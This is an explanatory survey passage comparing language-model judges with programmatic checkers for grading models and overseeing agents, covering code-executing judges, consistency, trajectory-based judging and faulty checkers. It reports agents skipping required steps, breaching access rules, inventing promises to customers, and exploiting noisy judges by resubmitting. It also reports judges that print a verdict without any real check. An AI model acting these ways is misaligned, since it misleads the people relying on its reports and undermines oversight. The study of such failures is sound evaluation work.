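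Training compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.1 and four earn 0, for an average of 0.275. The first two become more likely and the other six less likely, including the two that earned 0.1 for reaching the right verdict despite faulty code. Training skips questions on which all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, because there is no difference to learn from. It also ignores the interpreter's output when updating the model, so the model doesn't memorise it.

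One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, started by imitating about 10,000 correct judgments that Gemini 2.5 Flash had made with code. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher and instead alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own correct attempts, keeping the shortest ones or those with the fewest uses of code. Averaged over the first five tests in the table, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 75.7% and TIR-Judge-Distill scored 73.0%.

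The table can't show how much of the improvement came from the code, because TIR-Judge also had more training. The researchers therefore trained another judge on the same data but without code execution. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following but slightly worse on chat and safety.

Larger judges that reason in words narrow the gap on some tasks but not others. RM-R1, which has 32 billion parameters to TIR-Judge's 8 billion, scored 95.4% on the mathematics test, slightly above TIR-Judge, but only 63.3% on the instructions that a program can check. Some of TIR-Judge's advantage on those instructions probably comes from its training data, which included more than 3,000 examples built from similar ones.

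Code helps little when the judge lacks knowledge. TIR-Judge-Zero barely improved on advanced science questions. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, it averaged 73.4%, close to Claude Opus 4's 76.5%, but on factual questions it scored 64.8% against Opus 4's 82.7%. Code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on checkable instructions from 75% to 84% but lowered its RewardBench score from 93.4% to 90.1%. The model sometimes kept calling the interpreter until it reached the limit.

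TIR-Judge-Zero was still wrong on 19% of the comparisons involving checkable instructions, even though a correct program would settle them. Only about 1% of its code had syntax or formatting errors, so most of the wrong verdicts must have come from code that ran but tested the wrong thing, from the judge misreading the results, or from cases where it used no code.

### Where the jump from 42% to 72% comes from

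In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested a judge with a code tool. The tool raised the judge's agreement with the truth from below 42% to about 72%, according to *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language model judges in software engineering.

One study paired a correct solution to each of 310 competition programming problems with a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the language model judges picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. With code execution, a judge based on GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 31% to 71%, and one based on GPT-4o with detailed instructions improved from 38% to 72%.

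A judge that guessed at random would score about 50%, so these judges must have systematically preferred the wrong solutions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which were all GPT models, favoured the style of GPT-4's code. The first 12 of the 34 percentage points that the GPT-4o judge gained only brought it up to the level of guessing. The experiment shows that running code can overcome a strong bias, but a judge without such a bias is unlikely to improve as much.

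Results on other tasks were mixed. On easy programming problems, where the best judges already scored above 97%, adding code lowered accuracy by up to 9%. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with code scored about 56%, and the GPT-4o judge with detailed instructions and no tools beat them all. Tools did help that judge on a different mathematics test.

### From calculation errors to translation errors

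To write a test, a judge has to translate the criterion into code. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) studied how well six models do this. The models either solved a problem directly or wrote a program to solve it. The programs were in ordinary Python or used Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical and arithmetic formulas can all be true at once. The test set had 100 problems each for calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles.

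Models did worse writing a program than solving the problem directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type. (The paper's separate counts for reasoning and other models add up to 16.) Direct solving consistently worked better on trip planning, but programs worked better for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on meeting planning, and for Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest model, overall.

The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution, which fixed most of those failures. Revision could not help when a program ran normally and returned a wrong plan, because there was no error message. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 faulty programs by hand and found that most stated a constraint incorrectly. One used 9:16 instead of 9:18 for a meeting time. Missing constraints and misuse of the solver were much less common.

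A judge's program is simpler than a solver's because it doesn't have to search for a solution, but it needs the same constraints. If the earliest permitted start is 9:18 and the program uses 9:16, it will wrongly accept a meeting at 9:17.

The risk of error in a verbal check grows with the number of cases, while in code it grows mainly with the number of different rules. Stability is a single rule, which a program applies to all 2,450 pairs in a matching with 50 agents per side. If a judge translates each rule correctly 99% of the time, its program for the matching is right 99% of the time. The judge in the earlier calculation, which tested each pair in words with 99.9% accuracy, had a 9% chance of a flawless check. For a timetable with 20 unrelated rules, however, the chance of translating every rule correctly falls to about 82%. Code should therefore help most with matchings and equilibria,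 where one rule covers many cases, and least with long lists of special conditions. The experiment fits this pattern, since in 10 of 12 combinations the success rate with Python on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the fifth with the fewest.

Translation errors are also more systematic than slips in calculation. A program that omits a rule accepts every outcome that breaks only that rule.

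Sometimes the program contains no real check. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally planned a trip in its reasoning and then wrote a program that just printed the answer. A judge could do the same by deciding in words that a matching is stable and then running a line of code that prints "stable". Anyone relying on the verdict would have to read the code to notice.

### Scores from early 2026

In *ConstraintBench*, a benchmark from February 2026, models worked on formal problems without code. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every constraint in 65% of tasks and finding an optimal solution in 30.5%. The hardest task was assigning crews, where on average only 0.8% of the models' solutions met every constraint. Models often misunderstood constraints on duration, and they could just as easily make that mistake when writing a program.

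*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compared models with and without code execution on 329 problems. Each problem asks the model to find a mathematical object that obeys certain rules, such as a graph without triangles, or to answer that none exists. Models with code execution could use Python and general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds.

| Model | Fully correct, words → code | Yes-or-no verdict correct, words → code | Cost per problem, words → code |
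|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% → 80.9% | 79.0% → 94.2% | $0.282 → $0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% → 77.5% | 56.8% → 90.9% | $0.425 → $0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% → 72.9% | 67.2% → 86.3% | $0.141 → $0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% → 70.5% | 72.0% → 91.8% | $0.067 → $0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% → 41.3% | 49.2% → 51.1% | $0.073 → $0.058 |

Of these measures, the yes-or-no verdict on whether a solution exists is the closest to judging. "Does any graph obey these rules?" has the same form as "Does any other deal dominate this one?", and answering "no" to either requires ruling out every possibility. Always answering "yes" would be right 69.3% of the time, because that share of the problems has a solution. Without code, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score below that. With code, four of the five models in the table score clearly above it.

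Some of this improvement reflects a limit on response length. Without code, 55 of GPT-5.5's 109 failures came from hitting the limit, compared with 10 of 63 with code. Longer reasoning might therefore have narrowed the difference. GPT-5.5 still submitted 44 invalid solutions with code, compared with 40 without it. It could have used code to test those 44 before submitting them, so it probably misread some rules or tested the wrong thing.

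These scores understate how well the models do on typical problems, because Pati and colleagues included a problem only if at least one of six leading models had failed it. The scores are also out of date, since newer models have replaced those in the table and probably do better both with and without code.

### When code is cheaper

Code execution nearly halved GPT-5.5's cost per problem, although total tokens rose from about 10,900 to 12,100. The cost fell because the model wrote less than half as many tokens, and each token it wrote cost six times as much as a token it read. The average time per problem also fell, from 175 seconds to 91.

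Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more to run with code because it ran without extended reasoning, so its answers in words were short and cheap. Those answers were usually wrong, so code cost less per correct answer, at about 25 cents compared with 36.

Allowing fewer rounds can undo these gains. When the researchers cut off the recorded runs after four rounds instead of eight, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 63.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.5% to 33.7%. The models didn't know about either limit and might have used four rounds better if they had.

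How much a judge saves by writing code depends on the number of cases and where the data is. By the earlier estimate, checking all pairs of a matching with 50 agents per side takes about 49,000 tokens of verbal reasoning, which costs $1.47 at GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens. A 300-token program that reads the preference lists from a file costs about a cent to write. If the judge has to copy the lists into its program, it must write 5,000 names, which costs at least 15 cents and creates more chances for error. For the prisoner's dilemma, a few sentences of reasoning cost less than a program.

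### Right once and right every time

Most of these tests measure whether a model is right on one attempt. But a judge may give thousands of verdicts, and it should give identical outcomes the same verdict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in groups of four close variants.

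*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

A judge that works from tables or text may well be more consistent than this, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. But the result shows that a model can score high on single attempts and still answer unreliably, even on easy questions.

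Even rare random errors matter when an agent can resubmit. If a judge wrongly accepts an invalid schedule 2% of the time, an agent that submits it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it accepted at least once. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each submission lowers this to about 6%, but voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Anyone can test a judge for inconsistency without knowing the right answers. Renaming the players in a game or reordering the rows of its payoff table doesn't change whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, as long as the strategies are relabelled to match. If the judge's verdict changes, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

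A judge that writes a new program for every verdict can also be inconsistent, because it may translate the criterion differently each time. Using one program for every outcome removes that variation, but any mistake in the program then affects all the verdicts.

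## How do judges compare with programs when they oversee agents at work?

In most of the tests so far, the judge had all the data it needed in its prompt. When an agent refunds orders or edits spreadsheets, the data is in databases, files and logs, and someone has to decide how much of it to show the judge. The judge can then be wrong because it lacks the evidence it needs, or because it has that evidence and reasons badly about it. It matters which happened, because more data helps only in the first case and a better model only in the second.

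Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. The agent skips this step, refunds the right amount and tells the customer so. The reply is the same as if the agent had followed the rule, so no judge can catch the fault from the customer's message and the reply alone. One line of code can catch it by searching the log for the eligibility check.

### What the program and the judge read

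A programmatic checker for agents usually inspects the final state of a database or application. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with a separate checker for each application. The checker queries a database, parses a saved file or uses a browser's debugging interface, depending on the application. In one task, the agent must add commission rates to a sales spreadsheet. The checker opens the workbook and confirms that certain cells contain the right formulas, values and bold headings. Tasks average about seven such checks, and the agent succeeds only if it passes all of them.

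The final state doesn't record everything the agent did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that overstep their instructions. It uses a program to compare the files before and after a run and find any that the agent created, changed or deleted. This comparison can't detect whether the agent read a file, so a language model judge reads the execution log to find which files the agent opened.

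Judges usually work from a record of the run, which may be a transcript of every action and its result, a series of screenshots, or just the agent's final reply. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, the judge sees only screenshots from the original run. It can't return to the site, because the site may have changed since the run. The judge therefore can't check anything that didn't appear on screen.

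### Small errors on a crowded screen

Wei and colleagues compared their programs with a language model judge on 120 completed tasks, using human annotators' verdicts as the reference. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then used the screenshots of those steps to score each item on a checklist, and could ask for more screenshots. The program used the same checklist.

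| | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task verdicts that matched the humans' | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Checklist items that matched | 97.3% | 92.2% |

A difference of five percentage points on single items became 15 points on whole tasks, because one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a task. If errors on the items were independent, a judge with this error rate would get all seven items right only 57% of the time. The judge's task verdicts were right more often than that, partly because an error on one item doesn't change the verdict when the agent has failed another.

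Wei and colleagues describe cases in which a faulty run looked fine. In one, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into the same cell. The correct and faulty results look almost the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can distinguish them. Agents also formatted the wrong selection or edited a field in a partly hidden panel. In terminal tasks, the decisive evidence could be an error message that had scrolled out of view or a missing output file.

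In the terminal cases, the judge failed because it never saw the evidence. The spreadsheet case is harder to classify. The image contained the evidence, but only as the position of some text relative to a thin grid line, so better vision would have helped the judge more than better reasoning.

The comparison favours the program in two ways. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because no program could fully check them. For example, a program may not be able to tell whether an arrow in a drawing application visibly connects the right two boxes. They also repaired the programs before the comparison. An earlier version of the programs agreed with the human annotators on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, much closer to the judge's 79%.

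A language model helped with those repairs. The researchers compared its verdicts with the programs' on 450 easier practice tasks. The verdicts differed on 159, and the researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to errors in the programs. The checker for a photo editor, for example, looked for tags in the wrong database and failed an agent that had tagged every photo correctly.

### What a judge misses when it sees only the reply

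*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much worse a judge does when it sees only the request and the reply. The experiment used a simulated customer support desk, where a script carried out each case correctly. A second program then made one change to a correct run and replayed it, so every label was exact and no human or language model had to supply it. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones.

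The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. One version received only the request and the reply, while another received every step and instructions to check each one. The table shows how often each version and a program with eight fixed rules flagged a run as faulty.

| Kind of run | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty step, same reply, right outcome | 43% | 100% | 60% |
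| Faulty step, same reply, wrong outcome | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Agent stopped too early | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The reply-only judge flagged 73% of the wrong outcomes in the third row, but it can't have detected the faults, because it received exactly the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run that the faulty one was made from. It flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not the outcome was correct. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds, and the faults in this row occurred only in cases that ended in a refund.

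Subtracting the judge's overall false alarm rate of 33% would still leave an apparent detection rate of 40 percentage points. Mohammadi instead subtracts the flag rate on the matching correct runs, which gives a detection rate of zero. The judge's flag rates on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26% when the same prompts ran on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The detection rate after subtraction was still zero.

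The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, but these are too few runs to show that it is safe to rely on. If 5% of real cases were faulty and its true false alarm rate were 3.6%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, 55% of its flags would be right. About 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be right.

The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 were the same sentence, an apology that offered a voucher. In one run that it missed, the agent followed the procedure and then added, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." Nothing in the record mentioned a subscription, but the judge found the steps correct and passed the run. This is a failure of reasoning, since the judge had all the evidence and only had to compare the reply with the record.

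The judge's instructions affected what it caught, as did the evidence it saw. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent used the wrong tool.

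These artificial faults may be easier to catch than the ones agents actually make. Mohammadi also had the same model run the support desk for 60 cases. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, and the reply-only judge flagged 11. Of the other 47 cases, the step-checking judge flagged 4 and the reply-only judge flagged 18. In the 7 faulty cases that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved.

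The rules had gaps too. They missed all 50 wrong-tool faults because none of them required a fixed order of steps. A rule requiring a fixed order would have caught them all, but it would also have flagged 27 of the 47 real cases that the other rules passed.

### A convincing answer without its source

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a similar failure with much stronger judges. An agent answered questions about a simulated company by searching its documents and messages. One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in the company's online workspace on a certain date. Someone had, but the agent never opened the page and reported that it didn't exist.

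Two language models read the question and the agent's answer. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 out of 1, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 gave the agent credit for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the workspace software). A program scored the answer 0 after comparing it with the simulation's event log, which supplied the reference verdict. The program also had a record of the agent's searches, which showed that the agent had never retrieved the page.

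Flynt suggests that this kind of failure is common, but the paper reports judges' scores for only this one answer. The judges could not have known that the page existed, so the case doesn't show much about how well they reason from evidence. It does suggest that a judge should be able to answer "can't tell", because a judge that has to give a score without the evidence can do little more than rate how convincing the answer sounds.

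Sometimes the objective limits which evidence an agent may use. Another question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion by a certain date. The agent read meeting transcripts that Patty's role did not allow her to see, and wrongly concluded that she could have known. The program counted seven breaches of the access rules. An agent could also break these rules and still reach the right answer, and a judge that read only the answer would find no error.

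### When the judge has the record

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on plans for using software tools. Each of the 3,808 tasks contains a request and a list of 8 to 19 tools. A model has to choose the right tools, supply their inputs and put the calls in order. A program produces the reference verdicts by comparing each plan with a known correct sequence. The program scores the choice of tools, the inputs, the order and how much of the request the plan covers. The judges score the same four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1.

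The study measures how close the judges' scores are to the program's. A judge that gives 0.5 where the program gives 1 gets half credit, so the percentage is not the share of correct verdicts. On hard requests, when the judges did not see the correct sequence, all six scored about 77–82%, regardless of size. Results for individual combinations of judge and planning model ranged from 69% to 85%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with those of a judge that gives every plan full marks. If the program scores a plan at *p*, that judge's agreement is 1 − |*p* − 1| = *p*, so its average agreement equals the program's average score for the plans. The table shows this comparison for the hard requests.

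| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for everything | Six judges, no correct sequence | Six judges, with correct sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |

Averaged over the five planning models, the best judge that wasn't given the correct sequence scored 79.7%, only about four points more than giving full marks to everything. On Llama-3.3-70B's plans, none of the six judges did meaningfully better than giving full marks. This was partly because the prompt made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by four to six points for the two weakest planning models, but by no more than one point for the other three. Combining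 the six judges did not beat the best single judge, and turning on extended reasoning in one of them, QwQ-32B, changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points.

Missing information may explain some of this ceiling. Verma and colleagues made requests harder by making them vaguer, while keeping the same correct sequence. The program scored plans against that sequence, but the judges had to guess it from the request, and a vague request may allow several good plans. In one case, a plan ran two independent calculations in the opposite order from the correct sequence. The program gave it a third of the marks for order, while QwQ-32B reasonably gave it full marks. Human annotators checked 120 hard plans, with one annotator per plan, and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores.

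Showing the judges the correct sequence helped some of them but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. One plan for forecasting a cloud computing bill used a predicted trend that no earlier step had calculated. Gemini identified this problem when it judged the plan without the correct sequence, but when shown the sequence, it described the steps as independent and gave full marks for order. Gemini's agreement was about the same with the sequence for a different task as with the correct one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a reference solution greatly reduced GPT-4's errors in judging mathematics.

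*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating reasoning, because its judge and human evaluators saw the same evidence. The study covers coding agents that must follow instructions about how to work, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. Five experienced engineers labelled 480 items as pass or fail, and their majority verdict was the reference. The table shows the judge's agreement with that verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa.

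| Kind of item | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A rule that a program could check | 0.86 |
| A requirement that takes some interpretation | 0.79 |
| The order or priority of several requirements | 0.69 |
| All items | 0.78 |

The judge gave the same verdict as the engineers on 89.4% of items. Agreement among the engineers was 0.83, so some of the judge's disagreements with them were probably on items where people also differ.

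At least 87% of the disagreements fell into three patterns in which the judge was too lenient. In 41%, it passed an item even though the evidence showed that the agent had met only part of the requirement. In 27%, it accepted two steps done in the wrong order because the agent had eventually done both. In 19%, it passed a requirement that the agent had acknowledged in its final report but hadn't acted on. A program can check the order of two steps by comparing their positions in the log, if it can recognise both steps. Zhu and colleagues' own system uses a program to do this in simple cases.

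### What access to the environment changes

A judge that can open files and query databases doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. In the comparison that Yu reviewed, the judge with tools also saw more of the agent's work than the one without. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving the same model the same record of a run, with and without access to the environment. They replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of the files, database or office document, and let the judge inspect it. For web searches, the judge could visit the sources.

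The test has 516 runs on 155 tasks. Scripts produced the reference labels for files, databases and office documents, and people checked them. Human annotators labelled most of the web searches, and a majority vote of six language models decided the rest.

Access raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for successful runs, from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without access, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so access brought both weaker models to about the level of a considerably stronger one.

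A judge that accepted every run would get a fairly high F1 of about 67 on office documents, because the published error rates imply that half of those runs were successful. GPT-5 mini scored below that without access (45 on presentations, 48 on text documents and 64 on spreadsheets) and above it with access (76, 72 and 82).

The separate error rates show where access helped. Each cell gives the rate without access and then with it.

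| Runs | Judge | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5 mini | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% |
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
| Files | GPT-5 mini | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% |
| Files | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | GPT-5 mini | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% |
| Databases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |

There were only 38 spreadsheet runs, so those figures are rough. With access to the files, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised far more of the successful runs but still accepted about half of the failed ones, although a script could tell the two groups apart. A judge may open a file, find roughly what it expected, and stop before it reaches the requirement that the agent missed.

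Shi and colleagues sorted the errors that remained when the judge could use tools. In DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments on files, only about 7% of these errors came from using the wrong tool or not using a necessary one. In 56% the judge misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. These last two kinds of mistake made up 78% to 100% of its remaining errors, depending on the type of task.

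More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with and without extended reasoning. Both are older models, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

One of the wrong conclusions was about a task to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. The agent moved only one file from each pair. The judge compared the contents of every file, correctly identified all seven pairs and noted that one copy of each was still in the original folder. It considered the strict reading of the task, under which both copies had to move, but decided the agent's interpretation was defensible. It therefore accepted the run, which the script had correctly marked as a failure.

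## When does the programmatic checker give the wrong verdict?

Most of the comparisons so far treated a program's verdict as the truth. But programs make mistakes too, as Wei and colleagues found when a language model's disagreements led them to 76 errors in their own checkers. There are four main kinds of fault. The bakery from earlier, which can bake at most four things a day and at most three loaves, can illustrate each of them:

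- The specification omits something that matters. Without the limit on loaves, the checker accepts four loaves, worth 12.
- The specification states something wrongly. If it requires fewer than three loaves, the checker rejects the best plan, which is three loaves and one cake.
- The code has a bug. If it reads an empty cell as zero, a plan with no number of loaves passes the limit.
- The reference answer is wrong. If the answer key gives the highest profit as 12, the checker rejects the plan that earns the true maximum of 11.

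Testing the code against its specification can find only the bug, because the code meets that specification in the other three cases.

### Missing rules

A specification often omits requirements that everyone in the business takes for granted. In an example from *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the task may mention only a refund, while company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards.

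Adding the missing rule can make the checker too strict. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the rule requiring a fixed order of steps caught every run in which the agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real cases that the other rules had passed.

Mohammadi lists the reasons, and some runs had more than one. In 25 runs the agent passed the case to a human more than once, in 17 it did so without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. The 17 runs arguably broke no rule, because the written procedure requires an eligibility check before the agent moves any money, and passing a case to a human moves none. The fixed-order rule was copied from the script behind the correct runs, so it rejected other acceptable ways of working. A looser version that allowed extra steps still flagged the 17 runs.

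An answer key leaves out even more, because it records only the final result. Li and Hai made 5,545 faulty optimization formulations of kinds that their tests can detect in principle. Of these, 1,321 (24%) still gave the right optimum, so a checker that compares the optimum with a correct answer key would accept them.

### A specification of the wrong game

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), which corrects the first release of the same study, provides a clear case of a wrongly stated specification. In one of its games, two players each get a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim to have that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer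 loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

The first release described different payoffs from the ones in the code that ran the games. For example, in its description, players received the number they claimed. The researchers used the described payoffs to calculate that players with a 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34% of the time, and they measured language models against that target.

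For the corrected release, they ran an exact solver on the payoffs in the code. In the equilibrium it found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 and a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case, and everyone else is honest. Across hands of 1, 2 and 3, players therefore bluff two thirds of the time. Part of this can be checked by hand. Each claim from 3 to 6 is a bluff one third of the time, so a challenge gains 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, and players have no reason to prefer challenging or not.

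A separate best-response routine then calculated how much a player could gain if only that player changed strategy. The gain was zero, up to rounding error, against the solver's equilibrium and about 1.05 points a round against the old strategies. That is a large gain, since the old strategies earned about 1.40 points a round.

The gain has two sources. Under the old strategies, players bluff only by claiming 6 and challenge every claim of 5 or 6. An opponent with a 1, 2 or 3 can therefore always claim 4 without being challenged, which adds about 0.72 points a round. The opponent can also stop challenging claims of 5, which are always honest. These come up one round in six and each mistaken challenge loses 2 points, so this adds another 0.33.

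The best-response routine is a useful check because it is simpler than the solver and doesn't depend on how the strategies were found. But its verdict is only as reliable as the payoffs it uses. If both programs had taken the payoffs from the first release, they would have analysed a different game from the one that was played.

In some fields, one can prove that a specification is wrong. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, accepts machine-checked proofs against its own specifications. A proof can show that the reference program violates them, that no program can satisfy one of them, or that no program can satisfy several together. Without such proofs, an agent that fails an impossible task looks incapable.

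### Code that filled in missing answers

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found a serious bug in their setup, which limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The code then filled in a move without recording that it had done so. In the bluffing game, it filled in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the code filled in defection, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves. The first release had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the code filled in half the item's value to the bidder, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to play perfectly.

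The bug also made the wrong target look right. The code's default move in the bluffing game was never a bluff, so it lowered the recorded bluffing rate. In the last two rounds, players with a 1, 2 or 3 appeared to bluff 34% of the time, and the first release reported that the models had converged on the target. Among real answers, the rate was 52%, and the correct equilibrium rate is 67%.

The researchers found the invented moves by comparing each recorded move with the raw text of the response. A checker should do this routinely and count an empty answer as missing.

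### Wrong answer keys

Li and Hai checked the answer key of NL4OPT, a set of word problems about optimization. Each problem has an official formulation and a published answer, and the two should agree. The researchers solved each formulation twice, once allowing fractions and once requiring whole numbers. In 18 of the 207 problems they could match (9%), neither result equalled the published answer. For example, one formulation has an optimum of 6 but a published answer of 8. Four of the published answers are −100,000, which looks like a code for "no solution", but all four formulations have a solution if fractions are allowed.

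This check proves that two official records contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. If the published answer is wrong, a checker that relies on it will reject every correct solution and accept any formulation that gives the same wrong number.

A checker may also be wrong when the solutions it rejects agree with each other. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends investigating the reference whenever several separately written programs agree with each other but not with it. While building and auditing their tests, the researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

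But agreement among training runs doesn't prove that the tests are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that five runs shared the same wrong convention, which looked exactly like a fault in the tests. The same study shows how hard it is to audit a checker. The researchers examined all 2,821 programs in one group that a weak set of tests had passed and a stricter set had failed. As they refined their criteria, the share they considered truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. The other failures had causes such as stricter tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

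### Audits of agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for assessing whether a benchmark meets two conditions. Task validity means an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the checker passes the agent if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

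*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how far rules and language model judges fall short of outcome validity. It collected 1,302 runs by AI agents on five web-task benchmarks, and experts labelled each run as a success or failure. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Accepted runs that really succeeded | Real successes accepted | Runs accepted per 100 real successes |
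|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |

The rules rejected 44% of real successes, so the agents looked much worse than they were. Rules tend to accept only the solutions their writers thought of. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a certain model of phone on a classifieds site and make an offer, the agent may choose a suitable listing that isn't the one in the rule. The judges made the opposite error and accepted many failed runs.

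These results depend partly on opinion about what counts as success on a web task, and two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the runs that both labelled. The judges are also old, and newer ones probably do better. The rules' reliability varied a lot between benchmarks. All the runs they accepted on WorkArena, a set of office tasks, had really succeeded, but only a quarter of those they accepted on AssistantBench had, and that benchmark has just 33 tasks.

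Even careful review doesn't remove every fault from a checker's tests. Zhang and colleagues describe the history of SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software problems. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

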